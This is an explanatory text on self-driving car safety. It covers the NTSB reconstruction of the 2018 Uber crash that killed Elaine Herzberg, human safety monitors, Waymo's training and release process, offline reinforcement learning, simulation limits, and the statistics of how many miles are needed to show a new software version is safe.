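The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

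| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | First detected; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
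| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alarm sounds and car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors had detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software could not predict her path. It used an object's past positions to predict where it would go, but discarded them whenever it reclassified the object. As Herzberg walked steadily across the road, the software therefore kept treating her as a new object with no history. It never classified her as a pedestrian because it did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

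Uber's engineers built in the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the system held off braking while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to act, but it did not alert the operator. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely, not just to reduce the force of the impact. If the brakes had taken full effect 1.2 seconds before impact, at the system's limit of 7 m/s², the car would have hit Herzberg at roughly 18 mph instead of 39.

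The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

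That left Vasquez as the only protection in an emergency. An in-car camera showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and kept her eyes there for five seconds, during which the car travelled about 100 metres. Her phone was streaming a television show, but her lawyers later said that this phone was on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another one. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact.

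The investigators named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. They also blamed Uber for failing to guard against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber had originally put two people in each car but switched to one in autumn 2017 so that it could run more cars. Managers could review video of the operators but rarely did. In the 11 months to February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash.

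Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs.

Uber was testing a version of its software that it had installed across its fleet of these Volvos. It collected data on such drives and improved the system centrally, so the car was not learning online as it drove. The crash was not an exploratory error either, because the car did not pull into Herzberg's path as a way of trying out an action. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, described the crash as one about testing systems under development, according to TTNews. But a car that did learn in traffic would also need a supervisor, and there would be the same problem of keeping that person alert.

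Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 mph. It put a second operator back in each car and monitored the operators' attention as they drove. It also removed the braking delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on and changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 correctly identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact.

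Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019, the prosecutor handling the case found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and said police should investigate Vasquez further, Fortune (2019) reported. Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because leaving her to do that job alone made a crash inevitable.

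Vasquez broke a clear rule, but Uber knew that other operators were breaking it too. A company that relies on human attention as its last safeguard should plan for that attention to lapse.

### Sixteen crashes with a monitor aboard

Safety monitors still fail to prevent some crashes. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, which tests robotaxis in Texas, after identifying 16 crashes involving its cars in Dallas and Austin. A safety monitor was in the driver's seat during all of them, according to The Machine Record, an online register of incidents. Some cars changed lanes into the path of other vehicles or failed to slow down for stopped ones. Others hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. One crash caused a minor injury.

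NHTSA said the cars' behaviour might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Avride replied that its rate of incidents per mile had steadily fallen. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because their software might make them change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. The recall required a software update for every affected car by the end of that month.

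A sudden lane change gives a monitor very little time to react. If the test car drifts sideways at 1 metre per second towards a car 1.5 metres away, the monitor has 1.5 seconds to notice, decide that the movement is a mistake and correct the steering. Overriding every lane change would be safer, but the company would not find out whether the software could complete one.

These crashes include only the cases in which supervision failed, so they can't be used to measure how well the monitors performed overall. The monitors would have caught 99% of potential crashes if they prevented another 1,600, but only half if they prevented 16. Supervisors outside the car can also make mistakes, as a remote-assistance error in Austin showed.

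### Owners as supervisors

A Tesla owner using driver assistance has the same basic task as Vasquez, without a safety driver's training or a second person in the car. Recent US crash filings show that people have died while these systems were engaged.

Tesla's driver-assistance systems were involved in a record 236 reported crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. In another case, a Tesla crossed a median and killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. Tesla's own data showed that its driver-assistance system was on, according to *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026). *Tesla Autopilot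 or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added further cases in November. These reports may overlap, so adding up their figures could count some deaths twice.

The filings show that a system was engaged, but not that it caused the crash. A car stationary in a live lane may have stopped because the software detected an obstacle that wasn't there, but the driver could also have braked, or the car could have broken down or already hit something. Tesla redacted the explanations in both cases, so the public cannot tell which happened. The word "engaged" also doesn't show whether the driver was watching the road or had time to intervene.

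A monthly crash total also doesn't show whether the systems are becoming more dangerous, because it depends partly on how far people drive with them. A meaningful comparison would need the miles driven with each system and version on similar roads, and the crash rate of similar cars driven manually.

There is also no sign in these reports that any of the cars was experimenting. Such crashes could have been caused by an ordinary software mistake that the supervisor failed to correct, or by the driver's error alone. To distinguish between these explanations, investigators would need a second-by-second record of what the car detected, what it did and where the driver was looking, like the one they had in Tempe.

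## Retraining away from the road and approving the new version

Commercial developers do most of their training away from the road, so they do not have to supervise a car while it learns. The main remaining risk is that a new version drives worse in traffic than they predicted from their tests.

### Waymo's inner and outer loops

In its December 2025 account, Waymo describes three AI systems adapted from one large neural network, the Waymo Foundation Model. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator produces the surrounding traffic and the sensor data, and the Critic grades the driving.

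In the inner loop, the Driver trains by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic, using the Simulator and the Critic.

The outer loop starts with driving on real roads:

1. The Critic searches recordings of driverless trips and flags poor driving.
2. Waymo generates a better way to handle each flagged event.
3. The Driver trains on these improved examples.
4. The Simulator tests the retrained Driver, and the Critic checks that the problem has gone.
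5. Waymo sends the new version to its cars if its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

The largest models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the large "teacher" models do, and it runs the students in its cars.

Waymo warns in its August 2026 account that without a good Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". But all three systems come from the same foundation model, so they may make the same mistakes. If that model misreads a road worker's gesture, the Driver may ignore the gesture and the Critic may not flag the error. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and communities, which could reveal some of these errors. Neither account gives the Critic's error rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much poor driving it misses.

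### Learning from recordings alone

A developer can also train a policy on a fixed set of recordings without any new driving, which is called offline reinforcement learning. Each entry contains a state, the action the car took, the reward and the next state. The software learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward if the car takes action a in state s and then drives as well as it can. Training moves each estimate towards a target:

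y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over every action a′ available in s′. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the maximum may select an action that no car in the recordings took in that state.

In the left-turn example, completing the turn earns 1 point, waiting loses 0.2 and a collision loses 1,000. Suppose one in 500 turns through a four-second gap ends in a collision, so the true value of taking that gap is about −1. If every recorded car waited for a six-second gap, the data contain only successful turns, and the network might estimate that turning through the four-second gap is worth 0.95. Waiting is worth 0.8, so the dangerous turn has the higher estimated value and is selected. The error then spreads backwards, because the value of approaching the junction is calculated from the estimated values of the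 actions available there.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, points out that ordinary reinforcement learning corrects its overestimate of an action when the policy tries that action and observes the result. Offline learning avoids the danger of such trials, but it can't correct its errors this way.

Researchers compensate by making the learner pessimistic. Some methods reduce the estimated value of actions that are missing from the data. Others keep the new policy close to recorded behaviour, as *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) does with paths based on expert driving. If a method deducts 0.3 from the value of the four-second turn, the value falls to 0.65 and the car waits. It would wait even if the turn were safe, so pessimism limits how far a policy can improve on the driving it learned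 from.

### Replayed and reactive traffic

Because replayed traffic doesn't respond to the car, a replay can make a new version look worse or better than it is. Suppose a van was closely following the recorded car, and the new version brakes where the old one drove on. In a replay, the van keeps to its recorded path and hits the car, although a real driver would probably have braked. Conversely, if a driver made room for the old version to merge, the replayed driver will make room again, however badly the new version merges.

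*AETHER* (2026) introduces a simulator with reactive traffic and pedestrians, and reports that replay testing systematically counts collisions as the driving software's fault when the software did not cause them.

Reactive traffic can also be wrong, because another model must predict what people will do. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) says popular benchmarks mainly measure how realistic simulated traffic is and do not adequately test how it responds when the car drives differently from the recording. Some researchers therefore train with reactive traffic but test with replays. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) does this so that errors in the simulated drivers don't affect the car's score.

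Tests against recordings also need few resources, and their results may predict closed-loop performance. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) found that models trained with more computing power predicted recorded traffic better and also failed less often in closed-loop simulation. It compared different sizes of the same kind of model, while earlier studies, which found no such link, compared different kinds.

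Simulators that reconstruct recorded scenes are also limited by what the cars happened to capture. Waymo (2026) built its newer World Model on Genie 3, a model trained on a very large collection of videos, to create situations its fleet has never observed, such as driving across the Golden Gate Bridge in light snow. This greatly expands what Waymo can test, but Waymo has the least real data for checking the simulation in these situations.

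### Where simulation and the road differ

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving at nine companies in six countries. The interviewees repeatedly mentioned differences between simulated and real sensors, materials and reflections. One added that a model can behave differently after engineers convert and compress it for the car's computer. Developers therefore have to test the converted model again.

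The appearance of simulated vehicles can affect a test. In *RECAST* (2026), the same planner got different results against vehicles that moved identically but were drawn by different methods. A developer could therefore mistake a flaw in the graphics for a flaw in the driving.

Reinforcement learning can make these differences more dangerous because it rewards a policy for exploiting the simulator's errors. If simulated drivers always brake when a car cuts in, the policy learns that cutting in is safe. *OPTED* (2026) warns that training on large numbers of simulated images increases the risk of overfitting to the simulator. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that a driving policy trained on 100 million samples from the CARLA simulator clearly beat earlier methods on a long-route benchmark there, but it leaves transfer to real roads for future work.

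Waymo's low rate of serious crashes suggests that a developer can make simulation close enough to reality for most driving, though Waymo also relies on real recordings and its onboard validation layer.

### Faults that retraining introduces

A neural network uses many of the same parameters in different situations, so changing them to fix one problem can affect driving elsewhere. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) describes an extreme case, in which a policy trained on recordings starts learning from new experience and enters situations where its value estimates can be badly wrong. Updates based on those estimates can destroy a policy that worked well.

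Average results can hide a regression. For example, a new version might cut a fleet's crashes from 100 a month to 80 but quadruple the risk to motorcyclists at dusk, with crashes involving them rising from 2 to 8.

Developers therefore run regression tests, which put each new version through situations that earlier versions handled well or learned to handle. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo runs each candidate version through a set of simulated conflicts and counts collisions and serious injuries. Such tests can only find regressions in situations the developer thought to include. For example, Waymo's recall over cars passing stopped school buses covered software beginning with the release of 20 August 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*.

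### Data shaped by the previous version

The cars' current policy also determines what data the next version can learn from. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human driving but now has far more miles of driverless data. The driverless data is useful because it shows the mistakes Waymo's own policy makes, which recordings of human driving cannot. But it also reflects how that policy tends to drive, so keeping older human recordings in the training data preserves some variety.

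The mix of roads can change over time. According to Tesla, motorways accounted for 73% of miles driven with FSD (Supervised) on its newer hardware in North America in early 2024, but only 62% in late 2025. About half of this drop had happened by the third quarter of 2024, before version 13 was released at the end of that year. Version 13 can therefore explain at most part of the drop, although Tesla attributes the shift to it. City streets would make up a larger share of the training data for a version trained on the later driving.

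Safety restrictions can also cut off data. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo stopped all freeway trips in November 2026 after its cars repeatedly entered closed lanes. The restriction protects road workers, but until it ends, Waymo's passenger service can't provide new recordings of the situation the company needs to fix. Waymo would have to use existing recordings, simulation or test drives.

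### Waymo's twelve readiness criteria

Waymo uses twelve criteria to review a new version before release. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, describe these in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025). The table groups the criteria by subject.

| Group | Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse |
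| | Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it could do |
| | Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| Driving | Collision avoidance testing | How well it avoids crashes when other road users create a conflict |
| | Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity |
| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
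| | Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| | High-severity assessment | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury |
| Known problems and monitoring | Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible result |
| | Risk management | Whether staff resolve the more serious risks on time |
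| | Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service and readiness to suspend them |

For collision avoidance, Waymo compares the new version with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the conflict. This standard is demanding because many real drivers are distracted, tired or drunk. Waymo predicts collision risk by combining real crashes and near misses with simulations of what else could have happened, so simulator errors can affect this result too. It also checks whether the predicted risk is higher than for earlier versions. A separate "hillclimbing report" tracks measures that should improve from one version to the next.

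No formula combines the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues say no criterion outranks the others, and a version that misses one target is not automatically rejected. They argue that nobody can yet combine such different risks into a single number. This is reasonable, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of the people deciding.

The paper does not publish Waymo's targets, so two companies could follow all twelve criteria and release cars of very different quality. Favarò and colleagues also say the criteria alone are not enough to establish that a system is safe. Axios notes that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour Waymo, because it has a long head start in testing and real-world driving.

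### Who approves a release

An expert responsible for each method writes a report on the new version. A steering committee of senior leaders considers the reports together and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then makes the final decision. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation begins, which makes them harder to relax for a version that misses them.

According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the board consists of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, so some of the people who decide also have reasons to want a release. A separate team checks whether the process works as intended, but it too is part of Waymo. Favarò and colleagues say that single events have blocked or restricted deployments, but not how many versions the board has rejected.

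A recent recall shows the limits of this process. CBT News reported that the board voted on 8 June 2026 to recall cars that might enter freeway construction zones. Waymo had updated every affected driverless car by 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*. Yet Rivers reports eleven more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Some may have had a different cause, but Waymo's tests had not shown that its cars would still enter closed lanes.

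### Silent running

A new version can also run in what engineers often call "shadow mode", while a person or an older version drives the car. It receives live sensor data and plans how it would drive, but its commands never reach the steering or brakes. The car records cases in which this plan differs from the actual driving. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla with first explicitly proposing shadow mode for production cars, as a way to select useful data. *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) adds that the human driver's decisions can serve as training examples.

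Silent running tests a new version on real roads, lighting and sensors without letting it control the car, so it can't hurt anyone. It can show that the software misses a pedestrian or would brake for a shadow. But traffic responds only to what the car actually does, so silent running can't show what would have happened if the car had followed the new version's plan. When that plan differs from what the car did, the difference alone also doesn't show which was right.

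Silent running is not one of Waymo's twelve criteria, though it could supply data for some of them.

### Staged rollout

Approval at Waymo also covers where and how widely the cars may use the new version. The Safety Board can introduce the version gradually, exclude conditions such as dense fog, limit the miles the fleet may drive and divide those miles between cities. For example, if Waymo is confident only that serious crashes will be rarer than one per 10 million miles, a limit of 1 million miles keeps the expected number of serious crashes below 0.1.

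A gradual rollout works well for common faults. Suppose a fleet drives 3 million miles a week, and a new version does something dangerous every 10,000 miles. If 1% of the fleet receives it first, there will be about three such events in the first week, compared with 300 if every car had it. But if the fault appears once in a million miles, the first group would take about 33 weeks, on average, to encounter it. Developers won't usually wait that long, so a rare fault can easily reach the whole fleet.

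Waiting is also risky when the new version fixes a known danger, because the other cars continue to run the old one. The June 2026 construction-zone update took two weeks to reach all of Waymo's affected cars.

Other companies also release software in stages. One of the nine people Song and colleagues interviewed described phases with mileage targets. However, the interviewees had no universal rule for deciding when a system had passed enough tests, and some said limited time and resources affected how much they tested. The researchers recruited seven of the nine through existing contacts and relied on the interviewees' own descriptions, so the study can't show how common these practices are.

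### What Tesla and Xiaomi document

Tesla also uses a learned simulator. Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's "World Simulator" is here* (2025) describes a system that generates views from several cameras, recreates dangerous situations and tests how the driving software responds. Tesla says AI can gain the equivalent of 500 years of human driving experience in the simulator in a day. This figure doesn't measure how closely the simulated driving matches real roads.

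In the physical tests described in Tesla's dossier for European approval, its engineering vehicles drove 793,000 miles in eight European countries without any collision that Tesla attributes to FSD (Supervised). Tesla also ran more than 230,000 tests at particular road features in six cities and reports no safety-critical events. The car passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests and failed about 77. These results are encouraging for a supervised system, but they don't show how it would drive with no one able to intervene.

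The dossier's fleet statistics are less useful for judging a new version. They separate crashes by road type, hardware and time period, but not by software version, so a regression in one release might not show up in the average. Tesla also says the figures don't account for differences in weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of each situation. Drivers may choose to use FSD (Supervised) when conditions are easy.

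The Chinese manufacturer Xiaomi has published more about training than about release decisions. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes training a driving policy by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic and testing it on 1,000 simulated scenes. Xiaomi reports that the policy had fewer collisions and completed more scenes than the version without this training. Its world model seems to have generated both the training and the test scenes, so the policy could have learned to exploit errors in the model that the test would not reveal.

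*X-World 1.6* (2026), which describes another simulator for a company's own driving policy, says internal road testers noticed improvements after training but gives no road-test figures. One interviewee told Song and colleagues that developers rarely share comparable results, sensor configurations or test procedures. Outsiders can count the crashes and recalls that companies report after a release, but they usually cannot repeat the tests used to approve it.

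## How much driving shows that a new version is safe

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a car more dangerous than a human driver can go tens of millions of miles without killing anyone. Although a long record of driving without a death is the most direct evidence that a car is safe, a version will usually leave service before it has driven far enough for its record to prove much.

### Miles without a death

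Suppose a car causes r deaths per mile on average, and that this rate stays the same from mile to mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is about

e^(−rn)

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the car has to drive far enough that a car with rate r would have had only a 5% chance of avoiding a death. Setting the expression to 0.05 gives

n ≈ 3 / r

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by the US research organization RAND, did this calculation using the 2013 death rate for American drivers, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher.

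In October 2025, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reported that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week. The fleet has grown since then. Waymo had counted 220.6 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, and its data page gives 271.3 million by the end of June, an average of about 3.9 million a week over those three months. The US road death rate has changed less. It was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, and Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports 1.02 for the first half of 2026.

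| Death rate to beat, per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death | Weeks at 2 million miles a week | Weeks at 3.9 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 (2013, used by RAND) | 275 million | 137 | 70 |
| 1.10 (2025) | 272 million | 136 | 70 |
| 1.02 (first half of 2026) | 294 million | 147 | 75 |

Waymo changes its software more often than this. It released the version with the school-bus fault in August 2025 and had updated its cars for construction zones by the end of June 2026, about 45 weeks later.

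RAND's figure is also well above what a single fleet needs, because a fatal crash often involves several vehicles. In 2024, vehicles in the United States were in a fatal crash about once every 59 million miles. By that measure, a fleet would need to drive 177 million miles without a fatal crash, which Waymo drives in 45 weeks.

Many good cars would also fail this test. A car with half the human death rate has a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the distance needed for the same confidence rises to 435 million miles. By RAND's method, showing that a car is 20% better than human drivers, allowing for deaths along the way, would take about 5 billion miles, which Waymo's fleet would need 24 years to drive at its present size.

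No developer could finish the test if every update reset the count to zero. But if all the old miles counted, a version with a dangerous regression would be credited with its predecessor's good record. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, say that assessors often make this all-or-nothing choice and that neither option is satisfactory. Developers can rely less on old miles by measuring something more common than deaths or by simulating rare events. They can also calculate how much the old miles should count.

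### Injuries and hard braking

Injuries are much more common than deaths. RAND puts the 2013 rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same formula requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury, a distance Waymo's fleet now drives in a week.

No large fleet avoids injuries, so a developer has to compare rates. Waymo's cars are in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. Across the whole fleet, that is about 3 crashes a week instead of 15. A version as dangerous as human drivers would have only about a 4% chance of having 8 or fewer crashes in a week, so a week of driving by the whole fleet is usually enough to show that a new version injures people less often than human drivers do. If only 1% of the fleet has the new version, the same test takes almost two years.

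Showing that a new version is as good as the last one is much harder. Suppose an update raises the rate of injury crashes by half, from 0.67 to 1 per million miles. The developer would need about 45 million miles of driving for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of confidence. The whole fleet would take nearly 12 weeks to drive that far, and the worse version would be on the road throughout.

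Using injuries to judge the risk of death also assumes that the two rise and fall together. Waymo's mix of crashes already differs from that of human drivers. Rear-end crashes make up about half of its injury crashes, but only a sixth of those in the human benchmark. A new version could change the mix again, so that fewer people are hurt but more die.

Hard braking is even more common. Tesla reports that automatic emergency braking activates 74% to 84% less often with FSD (Supervised) than when people drive similar Teslas themselves. But a car may brake less because it anticipates danger better or because it misses more hazards. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a safe outcome after braking does not show that the car needed to brake. To find out, analysts have to simulate what would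 have happened if it had not braked.

Salako and Muhammad also show that poor records can mislead even a cautious assessor. In one of their examples, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log records only the total number of errors, the assessor has to assume how many were of each kind, and assumptions that seem cautious can still make the monitor look safer than it is.

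### Simulating rare events

A simulator can produce rare events on demand. In a method called *importance sampling*, engineers make dangerous situations more frequent and then correct for this in the result:

estimated crash rate = (1/N) · Σ wᵢcᵢ

Here N is the number of simulated trips, and cᵢ is 1 if trip i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the real-world frequency of the situation in trip i divided by its frequency in the simulator.

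If a motorcycle cuts across the car's path at dusk on one real trip in a million, and engineers stage this on one simulated trip in 100, each simulated crash has a weight of 1/10,000. A million simulated trips then include 10,000 of these encounters instead of one. If 50 of them end in a crash, the estimated rate is 5 of these crashes per billion real trips.

The estimate depends on the accuracy of the weights and the simulator. If such encounters are ten times as common as estimated, the true rate is ten times as high. If real motorcyclists brake later than simulated ones, more simulated trips will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. The method also misses any danger that the engineers or their models fail to generate.

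Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of a human driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about how the system handles the kinds of crashes people have, but it provides less evidence about mistakes that only an automated driving system would make, such as misreading a temporary road layout that most people would understand.

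### Counting prior confidence

A developer already has some evidence that a car is safe before its road test begins, and Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the test results. The assessor starts with a *prior*, which gives a probability to every possible death rate, and updates it with those results. But when the test has few deaths or none, the estimated death rate depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which is hard to justify.

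Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use *conservative Bayesian inference* to avoid this problem. The assessor makes only a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver." Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the lowest final confidence. When there have been no deaths, this worst case gives

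confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here θ is the assessor's initial confidence, ε is the death rate the engineers aimed for, p is the human death rate and n is the number of miles.

If θ is 90%, the car must drive 69 million miles without a death to give 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If θ is 10%, it must drive 476 million, well above RAND's 275 million.

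The lower figure depends mostly on what the assessor believed before the test. A car no safer than a human driver would have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so passing the test only halves the assessor's doubt, from 10% to 5%. The assessor needs other evidence to justify the initial 90% confidence, and Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, experience with similar systems, or a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The last of these would be harder to argue for Waymo, because its onboard validation layer also relies on AI.

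A death also greatly increases the mileage the conservative method requires. Zhao and colleagues consider a claim that the death rate is below 4.12 per billion miles. After one death, a common Bayesian method that initially treats all rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even with θ at 90%.

### Carrying evidence across versions

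To decide how much an old version's miles should count, the assessor also has to state φ, the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. The worst case then includes three possibilities:

- Both versions are 100 times safer than human drivers.
- Both are just worse than human drivers.
- The old version was almost perfect, but the new one is just worse than human drivers.

Miles driven without a death in the old version make the second possibility less likely, but only miles driven in the new version can rule out the third, which is a regression.

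The table shows how far the new version must drive without a death if the old version has already driven 69 million miles without one. Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 100%, 99% and 80%, and the 95% figure follows from their formula.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles needed | Weeks of Waymo's driving |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 5 |
| 95% | 73 million | 19 |
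| 80% | 170 million | 44 |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessment of the old version started with 90% confidence in its design, whereas the assessment of the new one starts with only the weaker claim that it is probably no worse. An assessor with equally strong evidence about the new design could start again and require 69 million miles.

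Collecting more miles with the old version does not help much. If it had driven 271 million miles without a death, which is the distance Waymo's entire fleet has driven, the requirement in the last row of the table would fall by only about 15 million miles. With enough old miles, the requirement starts to rise, because it becomes more likely that the old version is near-perfect, while the assessor's doubt about the new one remains.

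So the result depends mainly on φ. A release process such as Waymo's twelve readiness criteria can support a high value, but changing φ from 95% to 99% changes the result by 54 million miles, and it is hard to see how anyone could judge φ that precisely. A developer could check how often its past updates made driving more dangerous, but it would have to use injuries or simulation, because deaths are too rare to show which updates were worse.

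Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied the same approach to a car that moves from winter to summer driving with unchanged software. They assumed 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit of adding more winter scenarios levelled off. They left cases where both the conditions and the software change for future work.

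Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work by Bishop and colleagues that applies conservative Bayesian inference to staged rollouts. The method links each stage to a conservative forecast of driving without failures. As the new version drives safely, the forecast improves and the developer can put that version in more cars.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's researchers published their latest peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles and, according to Waymo, compares 11 types of crash with human benchmarks, regardless of fault. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections.

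Waymo's data page uses the same methods and now covers almost five times the distance. The crash counts below are calculated from its published rates and percentages.

| Outcome, to the end of June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |

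Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and human drivers' crashes from police records in the same counties. It excludes freeways from the human benchmark and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that after one commercial launch in San Francisco, the cars drove in areas where the human crash rate was over 30% above the county average. A benchmark without this weighting would have made the cars look worse than they were.

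Drivers do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes, assuming that 32% go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the human figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those two comparisons slightly less favourable to Waymo.

The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles partly tested the effect of car age. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so having newer cars explains little of the difference. There is no comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how far they drive.

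The reduction in serious injuries is too large to be due to chance. Although there were only three crashes, the true reduction is probably at least 85%. For deaths, however, even a perfect record would not be enough to pass RAND's test. At the national rate for 2025, the test requires 272 million miles without a death, slightly more than Waymo has driven. Human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's distance at that rate. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths, and it includes them with serious injuries instead of reporting them separately.

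An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, supports the general result. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers crashes that several companies reported between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then estimated which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

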